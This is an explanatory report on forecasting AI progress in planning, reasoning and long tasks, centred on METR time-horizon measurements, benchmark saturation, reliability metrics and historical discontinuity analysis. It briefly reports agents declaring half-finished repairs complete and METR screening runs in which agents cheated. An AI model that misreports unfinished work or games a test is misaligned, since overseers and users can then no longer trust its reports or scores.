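# Forecasting progress in AI planning, reasoning and long tasks: sudden breakthroughs or steady gains

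## What is being forecast?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. Much of it now concerns three related abilities. Planning is choosing a sequence of actions, before or while acting. Reasoning is drawing conclusions through intermediate steps. Long-horizon execution is completing a task of many dependent steps, where an early mistake can spoil the result. Most experts expect AI to keep improving, but they disagree about how. Some expect steady gains that forecasters can extrapolate from past measurements, while others expect sudden breakthroughs that no earlier trend would have predicted. The difference matters to anyone who has to prepare, because a breakthrough may come without warning.

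### The systems

Most of these forecasts are about language models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Developers train it on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and whenever a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. The model learns skills such as translation and programming from examples, rather than from rules that developers write (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. The counterpart for robots is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

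Unlike a plain language model, which starts answering immediately, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before answering. This takes more computing power each time the model is used. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this extra computation and from further training after the initial stage, rather than from larger models alone.

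One important form of that further training is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each result, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or by running tests on code. The training algorithm then makes the steps that led to success more likely. This method works well for mathematics and programming but poorly for judgment tasks such as choosing a research direction, where no program can quickly check the result.

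An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. It needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it those tools, stores its notes and lets it retry when something fails. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a preprint survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A rise in an agent's test scores can therefore come from a better model or a better harness.

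### One project, three abilities

Suppose an online shop wants to move two million customer accounts to a new database without closing for even a day.

The engineer in charge has to plan the order of work. She could make the shop's software record every change in both databases, then copy the existing accounts to the new one, compare the two, switch customers over, and delete the old database last. Deleting it earlier would destroy the only good copy. She also has to keep planning during the work, because if the copying takes nine hours instead of one, she has to rearrange the remaining steps.

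The comparison then shows that the sign-up times for about half the accounts are off by exactly one hour. She has to reason to find the cause. All the faulty accounts date from the summer, when British clocks run an hour ahead of universal time. The old database probably stored local time while the new one uses universal time, so the copying script needs to be corrected.

The remaining work is execution. Someone has to change all sixty places in the code that still refer to the old database, run the tests after each change, and keep a record of what is finished. None of these steps is hard, but missing one could lose orders on the day of the switch.

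Each ability depends on the others. If a plan wrongly calls for deleting the old database, an agent that executes it carefully will delete the database, and even a good plan stalls at the first surprise the agent can't explain. Chen and colleagues describe models losing track of earlier decisions, declaring half-finished repairs complete, or drifting from the goal during software work that lasts several hours. In the shop, an agent might forget in the third hour that both databases must receive every change. Orders would then go missing, and an observer who saw only that could easily blame the plan.

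*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests execution separately from planning and knowledge. Each model was given the plan and all the knowledge it needed. In each turn it received a word, had to look up that word's number in a list, and had to add the number to a running total. Almost every model got the first step right nearly every time. But when the models had to answer without writing intermediate steps, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Planning cannot explain these errors, because the plan was supplied. Reasoning models lasted far longer, and GPT-5, a frontier model of August 2025, could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

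Planning and reasoning are harder to separate. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small model search for answers through a network of linked facts in which a path to the right answer always existed. When the model simply chose the best-looking next link, it often took attractive first steps that led to poor regions of the network, and it rarely recovered. When it simulated several steps ahead before choosing, it avoided more of these traps. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not planning, but their experiment supports the narrower claim that picking the best-looking next step is not planning. A reasoning model can also write "if I delete this now, I cannot compare later" in its chain of thought, which is a form of looking ahead. Sinha and colleagues define a reasoning task as one that requires planning the steps and then executing them, so the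 meanings of the two terms overlap even among specialists. The terms are best read as names for parts of the work rather than for separate components inside a model.

"Horizon" has two meanings as well. Chen and colleagues count a task's horizon in steps. The *time horizon*, the best-known measure of progress on long tasks, is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Both differ from context length, the amount of text a model can process at once. A model with a short context can still work through a long task if its harness summarises the work along the way, though a summary may leave out a detail that matters later.

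### Scores and charts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a broad knowledge test on which random guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93%, and differences between frontier models just below that ceiling may be noise. A benchmark is saturated when scores are too high to distinguish between models. Scores that level off at that point are not evidence that AI has stopped improving.

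The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. All models are on the same scale, so readers can compare old and new models even after individual benchmarks have saturated.

Many charts of AI progress have a logarithmic vertical axis. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts added. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so the distance from 1 hour to 2 hours is the same as the distance from 8 to 16. A quantity that starts at *y*₀ and doubles every *d* months has, after *t* months, the value

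*y* = *y*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ *y* = log₂ *y*₀ + *t*/*d*

The right-hand side grows by the same amount every month, so the line is straight. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a lasting bend means the doubling time has changed.

Progress that is steady in this sense can still be fast and feel sudden. If a time horizon started at one hour and doubled every six months, it would reach 16 hours after two years and 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work, after five. The last six months would add 512 hours, more than the previous four and a half years combined. Someone who checked the results only occasionally could mistake this for a breakthrough, even though the doubling time never changed.

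### Capability, reliability and impact

"AI will do the work of a software engineer by 2030" could be a forecast about a test, daily use or the economy. People who argue over such claims often have different forecasts in mind.

Capability is what a system can do, at least some of the time, under test conditions. Those conditions are usually easier than real work. Lee notes that benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas workplace tasks connect to other tasks, involve other people and have goals that may change halfway through. As a result, performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

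Reliability is a separate property, and an average score hides it. If an agent moves the shop's database correctly in eight rehearsals out of ten, it has shown the capability. The owner, who will do the move once, cares about the other two. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering and divide reliability into four parts:

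- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with faults, altered formats and rephrased instructions;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, which they use narrowly for how often it breaks rules and how bad the damage is.

Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how this differs from accuracy. They run every task several times and record the share of successes, *p*. Each task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks. If an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, every *p* is 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. If another agent succeeds on every task half the time, every *p* is 0.5 and its consistency is 0. Both agents have an accuracy of 50%, but only the first has tasks that a user can learn to trust it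 with.

Rabanser and colleagues studied 15 models released over 24 months and found that gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The study used only two benchmarks, a narrow basis for that conclusion, and it predates the frontier models of late 2026. It does establish that forecasters cannot infer a model's reliability from its accuracy scores.

An AI system's effect on society depends on much besides the system itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by the researchers, distinguishes the moment a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products and from its measurable effects on society. The gaps can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector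 came two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but people can open accounts without their workplaces reorganising around the software. Early evidence reported by Bengio and colleagues, from work published before December 2025, showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

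Forecasts that seem to conflict can both be right if they predict different things. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Even wide use of AI and job losses are different things to predict. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which British officials use to test policies, treats them as separate uncertainties, whereas an earlier edition put both under one heading.

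### The main positions

Forecasters hold four main positions on capability itself. Some expect steady gains to continue, as developers add computing power and data and make many modest improvements to existing methods. Others expect the gains to slow, because those inputs will run short or each addition will improve the systems less. A third group thinks present methods lack something essential, and that progress will jump when researchers find a new method that supplies it. A fourth expects the jump to come from a feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems until years of progress fit into months. Many people combine these positions, for instance by expecting steady gains until the feedback loop takes effect.

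Official scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses, not in what causes the progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it stalls, AI systems in 2030 quickly do tasks that would take people hours, with substantial human support. If it continues, they do many professional tasks on computers that would take a person a month. Hobbs and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to exclude any of the four scenarios and assigned no probabilities. The Government Office for Science describes three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, and expects some increase in capability in all of them. In either set, acceleration could come from a new method or a feedback loop, so observing it would not be enough to identify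 the cause. None of the four positions determines when AI will affect the economy. Sarma and colleagues describe a group of economic sceptics who may accept fast technical progress but still expect its economic effects to take until the 2040s or later.

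## What would count as a breakthrough?

People use the word "breakthrough" for four things. A jump in performance is a single advance far above the earlier trend. A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump. Crossing a useful threshold means becoming good enough for some purpose, which steady progress can also achieve. A new method is a different way of building a system, whether or not it improves scores. Two forecasters can agree on all the data and still disagree about whether a breakthrough happened if one counts new methods and the other looks for jumps.

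### One event, several verdicts

Jet-propelled cars changed the slope of the land speed record without an obvious jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a study of past technologies, treated the records as a single trend and found none that arrived more than ten years ahead of that trend. Yet soon after the first jet car, the record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising 164. When the researchers split the history into several trends, they found jumps of 12 to 25 years of progress, so whether the record jumped depends on how one defines the earlier trend.

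AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, brought a new method to its field, and other researchers soon adopted it. But AI Impacts found no jump in the contest's error rate equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace, though it had only two years of earlier results to judge from. Penicillin was also a new method, and it produced no jump of that size in American deaths from syphilis.

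Nuclear weapons arrived about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but they may not have been a jump in energy per dollar. AI Impacts found no clear progress on that measure, though the evidence on cost is weak.

Useful thresholds are the hardest of the four to see on a chart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, suggests that coding agents have already transformed software engineering, and a few people have told him that they no longer write code by hand. Yet the time horizon stayed on trend during the same period. One possible explanation he gives is that somewhat older models were already good enough, and products and working habits took time to catch up. His evidence is anecdotal, but the general point holds because the level of performance that matters depends on the purpose. An autopilot that gives the right commands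 99% of the time is useless, while a system that makes a real scientific discovery in 1% of its attempts could be extremely valuable.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a quantity that doubles every *d* days, the same calculation is

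size of jump = *d* × log₂(new value ÷ old value) − days elapsed

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents, and calls it moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if its researchers judge that the new point clearly departs from any reasonable continuation of the trend. Many advances that looked dramatic at the time fall below these thresholds. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a 2007 improvement in computer chess worth a bit over five years. The definition also excludes the first appearance of anything, such as the first scooter of a new model. Going from zero such scooters to one is infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate, which is no use for forecasting.

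Whether an advance counts as a breakthrough depends on which curve researchers use to extend the past trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in the size of earlier ships if that trend is treated as exponential, but 11 to 13 years ahead if it is treated as a curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

### How often technologies jumped

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. The researchers found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events. Most of these events appear discontinuous only when compared with patchy or ambiguous records. Grace (2020), who co-wrote the study, counts ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities and five more that caused robust ones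 of ten to a hundred years.

These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have them. AI Impacts treats the results as a loose upper bound. Even among these technologies, large and robust discontinuities made up an average of 1.4% of new data points and 14% of total progress.

The kind of measure also made a difference:

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of 10+ years | With a jump of 100+ years |
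|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| A product's performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Jumps were common in single features and rarer in measures close to a product's overall usefulness. One likely reason is that a determined builder can push one feature very far by neglecting others, for example by building an enormous ship that is expensive to run. Similarly, an AI developer could greatly extend a model's context length in one release without making it much more useful. The time horizon is closer to a measure of performance, so if this pattern holds, it should jump less often, though six trends are too few to establish a rule.

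### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

A recent candidate for a jump in AI came from Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. In January, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests models on software tasks, put the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. It later put that of Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes.

The increase from 320 to 719 is 1.17 doublings (log₂(719 ÷ 320)). METR's January data give a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, the increase would take about 153 days. It took 73, so Opus 4.6 was about 80 days ahead of the trend.

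This calculation mixes two versions of the measurements. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its curve-fitting that had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 include the correction, but the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 do not. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, it would be 256 minutes, and Opus 4.6 would be about 120 days ahead. Lewis gives the corrected value for Opus 4.5 as 293 minutes, which makes the lead 97 days.

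The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 matters much more. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for the model, the range of values its results support, is 5 to 66 hours. The table repeats the calculation for several possible pairs of values, using a doubling time of 131 days for all of them.

| Assumption | Opus 4.5 (minutes) | Opus 4.6 (minutes) | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| January value for Opus 4.5 | 320 | 719 | 80 days ahead |
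| Full 20% correction | 256 | 719 | 122 days ahead |
| Corrected value given by Lewis | 293 | 719 | 97 days ahead |
| Opus 4.6 at the low end of its interval | 293 | 300 | 69 days behind |
| Opus 4.6 at the high end of its interval | 293 | 3,960 | 419 days ahead |

The interval is this wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Both models attempted the same tasks, so an unrepresentative task would often shift both horizons in the same direction. The difference between them is therefore probably less uncertain than the last two rows suggest.

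METR has published about 15% of its tasks and keeps the rest private. On the private tasks alone, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by only 5 to 10%. If Opus 4.5 stays near 293 minutes, Opus 4.6 is almost exactly on trend and there is no jump. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few published tasks that involve optimising machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The improvement may well be real, though possibly confined to optimising machine-learning code.

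The result also depends on the choice of predecessor and doubling time. The previous record holder was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rather than Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 came out two months before Opus 4.6 and had about half its horizon, which puts Opus 4.6's lead over it at about 70 days. With the 89-day doubling time that METR found for models released since 2024, the lead over Opus 4.5 shrinks from 97 days to 42.

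None of these figures comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but no AI model could be expected to reach it. Ten years at a 131-day doubling time is about 28 doublings. Starting from Opus 4.5, that would mean a horizon of some 600,000 years of full-time human work. A threshold designed for ships and bridges is far too high for a quantity that doubles several times a year. A one-year threshold would be more sensible for AI, but METR's tests could not have confirmed even a one-year lead. To be a year ahead of trend in February 2026, Opus 4.6 would have needed a horizon of about 50 hours, and METR's longest tasks take about 30. METR's running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

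### Can a leap in capability have a size?

Lewis objects to all such calculations on a more basic ground, arguing that no scale of AI capability has equal units, so "big leap" has no fixed meaning. Each degree Celsius is the same step in temperature, but each point on a maths test may not be the same step in mathematical ability. A student who scores 6 out of 10 is not 50% better at maths than one who scores 4.

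The same results from the two Claude models can look like a large or small advance, depending on the unit. In minutes, Opus 4.6 added 426 to Opus 4.5's 293, a bigger gain than all earlier AI progress combined. In doublings, it added 1.3 to the roughly 13 that separate Opus 4.5 from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could manage tasks of about two seconds. Lewis also finds that each doubling corresponds to about six percentage points on METR's tasks, which makes the same update worth about eight points.

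Lewis thinks doublings are closer to what people mean by ability, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. He could answer an exam question for doctoral students in mathematics after weeks with the textbooks, and a doctoral student would need far less time, but few people would say the student is hundreds of times better at maths. There is also a case for minutes, because employers pay for labour by the hour, and a system that can take over twice as much work may be worth twice as much to them. Lewis accepts that the choice is partly a matter of interpretation.

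The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same difficulty. Epoch AI assumes that a model's benchmark score rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve, and that this curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. The assumption determines how large a gain in capability each extra point represents. Without it, Lewis argues, the scores only rank models and don't measure how far apart they are. An early version of the index rated the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about half the size of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive.

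The same doubt applies to changes of slope. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecasts that the faster rate will not last. The Epoch index also turned upwards in 2024, so the two measures appear to confirm each other. But Lewis suggests that METR's longer tasks may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than its very short tasks do. Scores would then start to rise faster once models had mastered the short tasks, even if the models were improving at a constant rate. In the Epoch index, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

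Suppose a forecaster trusts only the order of models and allows any rescaling of the axis that keeps better models above worse ones. The forecaster can then no longer measure the size of a jump or a change in slope. They can't use AI Impacts' measure in years either, because it requires extending a line, and a line that is straight on one axis bends on another. For example, the time horizon grew by about one minute a day between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Extending that linear trend would have put Opus 4.6 about eleven months ahead of trend, while extending the doubling trend puts it 80 days ahead.

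Rescaling the performance axis doesn't change the date on which a model first reached a given level, the gap between that date and the predicted one, or the time a rival took to catch up. A forecaster can still say "this model did in February what most of us expected in August". Counting new records is less useful because the count depends on how often companies release models. A developer that publishes a hundred small updates sets a hundred records, but would have set only one by publishing just the last.

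Lewis thinks people can judge some differences to be larger than others, as well as rank things. Almost everyone would agree that the United States and North Korea are further apart in democracy than Iceland and the United States, though democracy, like intelligence, has no units. An enormous leap in AI could be just as obvious. Time horizons can also still be useful for forecasting, despite his argument. METR found that steady doubling fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in minutes did. That is a sound reason to extend the doublings when predicting future horizons, but it does not make a doubling a unit of intelligence. His argument therefore defeats claims about leaps in capability in general, but not forecasts of when a system will reach a stated level on a stated test.

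### Criteria to write down in advance

For planning, a forecaster could have a program generate delivery-scheduling problems with unfamiliar rules, long enough that the best current model solves fewer than 5% of them. A breakthrough would be a model that writes a complete and valid plan for 90% of a fresh set before taking any action, at least a year before the forecaster's recorded prediction. The program can check each plan against every rule, and the harness must contain no separate planning software. A model could pass this test and still be unable to revise a plan partway through, as the engineer who moved the shop's database had to do when the copying ran late.

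For reasoning, the criterion might instead be a jump, such as one release that raises the best score from under 10% to over 80% on private problems that untrained people can solve, with the harness unchanged. The problems could resemble those in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. A company that released ten intermediate versions would never meet this criterion, even if its final model were just as good and arrived on the same day. The test could also give a false alarm if all the problems were about equally hard, because a modest improvement could then let a model solve most of them at once. It would also miss progress on judgment tasks.

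For long tasks, the level could be success on half of twenty new software projects that would each take a skilled person at least 160 hours, about a month of work. Each project has to be one connected piece of work. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could solve them side by side. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days from Opus 4.6's 719 minutes, models would reach this level in June 2027. They would reach it in January 2027 if the doubling time is 89 days, and in February 2028 if it is 196 days, which is what METR found for the whole period since 2019. Only a result before January 2027 would be early by all three rates. Paying people to attempt each project once, to measure how long it takes them, would cost at least $160,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour. The criterion would overlook a system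 that transforms the economy by doing millions of short tasks, and success on half the projects would not mean a system is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

For robots, a threshold based on usefulness works best. A test could use fifty homes that are absent from the robot's training data. Independent testers should choose them, since a company could pick tidy ones. Asked in ordinary words to clear the table, load the dishwasher and wipe the surfaces, the robot would have to succeed in 95% of attempts by a date fixed in advance, with no remote operator and in no more than twice the time a person takes. A robot that improved from 20% to 90% in a year would fail, although that would be a remarkable jump, and so would one that transformed warehouses but could not handle a wine glass. A pass would not show whether the robot succeeded because of a better model or better hands.

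## How long a task can AI systems complete, and how fast is that growing?

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The length of task that the best models can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months in more recent data. These figures come from METR. Many forecasts about long tasks start from them, so an error in METR's measurements would carry over into the forecasts.

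METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Agents seemed to fail more because they could not string many actions together than because they lacked the skill for any single step. The time human experts took to complete a task also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. Human time can therefore serve as a scale of difficulty, and a model's time horizon is its position on that scale.

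### Timing people and running agents

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that scores it. A typical task is to implement a function or train a classifier, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. The version of the test METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks.

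To find out how long each task takes, METR pays professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half.

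Each task typically gets about four human attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR could not obtain a valid human completion time for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

The people METR times have never seen the project before, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. METR compares these people with new hires or freelancers and warns that someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

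Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR first tries the new model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set, for a total of more than a thousand runs, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Software and human reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

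A time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, regardless of how long the agent takes. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so an agent with a two-hour time horizon may need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

### From successes and failures to one number

A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR describes this fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% to near 0%. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

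*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *P* is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length raises log₂ *t* by one, which multiplies the odds of success by exp(−*b*). A computer adjusts *h* and *b* until the curve fits the model's recorded successes and failures as closely as possible. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so that twenty variations on one problem do not count as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

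Claude Opus 4.5 provides a worked example. On METR's original set of tasks its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. A chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so

*b* × log₂(289 ÷ 27) = ln 4

*b* × 3.42 = 1.386

*b* ≈ 0.41

With this value the formula gives a prediction for a task of any length:

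| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve is shallow, so a task has to become more than ten times longer before the model's success rate drops from 80% to 50%. If *b* had been 1 and the 50% horizon the same, the 80% horizon would have been 111 minutes instead of 27. The two horizons can also rank models differently. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but The Decoder found its 80% horizon about level with those of older models.

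An AI system with a horizon of 289 minutes may succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, handled tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Its results on the rest varied from run to run. By the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, it would score at least 0.67 out of 1 on these tasks. Much of the uncertainty is about which tasks the agent can do, and a user who learns which ones those are can expect a success rate above 50%.

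Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, objects to the 50% success threshold. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their assignments. The objection is a fair warning against reading a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of dependable work, and horizons at 80% success are much shorter. It is weaker against the growth rate, because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

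METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that number mostly reflects the shape of the curve. METR fitted the curve to tasks of widely varying length and has little evidence about how often the model fails at trivial ones.

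### How fast the horizon has grown

METR estimates growth by plotting each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fitting a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring program had errors. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 models. The table gives the results for five of them in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

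| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

These are the January values, from before the March correction that lowered recent models by up to 20%.

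The horizon on the newer suite rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Those two models alone give a rough doubling time of 151 days, from 6.5 doublings in 986 days. METR's trend line, which also uses all the record-setting models in between, gives 131 days. The estimates differ because growth was uneven. The horizon doubled about every 174 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and about every 113 days from then to Opus 4.5.

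The next table collects METR's estimates. The yearly growth is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year.

| Published | Doubling time | Growth per year | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times | Original suite, models since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times | Original suite, models since 2023 |
| January 2026 | 109 days | 10 times | Original suite, models since 2024 |
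| January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6 times | Time Horizon 1.1, with the original values for models before 2023 |
| January 2026 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 |
| January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times | TH2, a suite with much longer tasks |

On both of the first two suites, growth is faster when measured from a later starting date. METR's 2025 paper suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that only six data points supported this. Results from two more years of models make it much more likely that the growth rate changed. The size of the change is still uncertain, because a trend line fitted to a short period depends heavily on the few models at each end.

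The most recent estimate is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November. The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that require judgment.

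The January estimate of 89 days and the November estimate of 110 days are based on different tasks, so the difference between them does not show that progress slowed. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 was already 109 days, nearly the same as the November figure. It is safer to conclude that recent doublings have taken between three and four and a half months, and that METR's data are not enough to determine which end of that range is right.

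An exponential curve, in which task length doubles at a steady rate, fitted METR's results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, in which task length grows by the same number of minutes each year. It also fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up until it reaches infinity on a finite date. METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. Until growth visibly slows, such a curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so the exponential's good fit is not evidence against a ceiling. Any estimate of the ceiling made before then would also change enormously with tiny changes in the data.

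### Why measurement failed above 16 hours

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds as often as it fails, so METR needs tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026). Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Cotra adds that agents have managed some very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a browser or a C compiler. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' time horizons would naively suggest.

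The shallow curve makes the shortage worse. With *b* at about 0.4, raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 60% doubles the estimated horizon. If a model succeeds on half of 31 long tasks, chance alone makes that rate uncertain by about nine percentage points in either direction, which is nearly enough to double or halve the horizon. Results on shorter tasks reduce this uncertainty somewhat, but similarities between tasks increase it.

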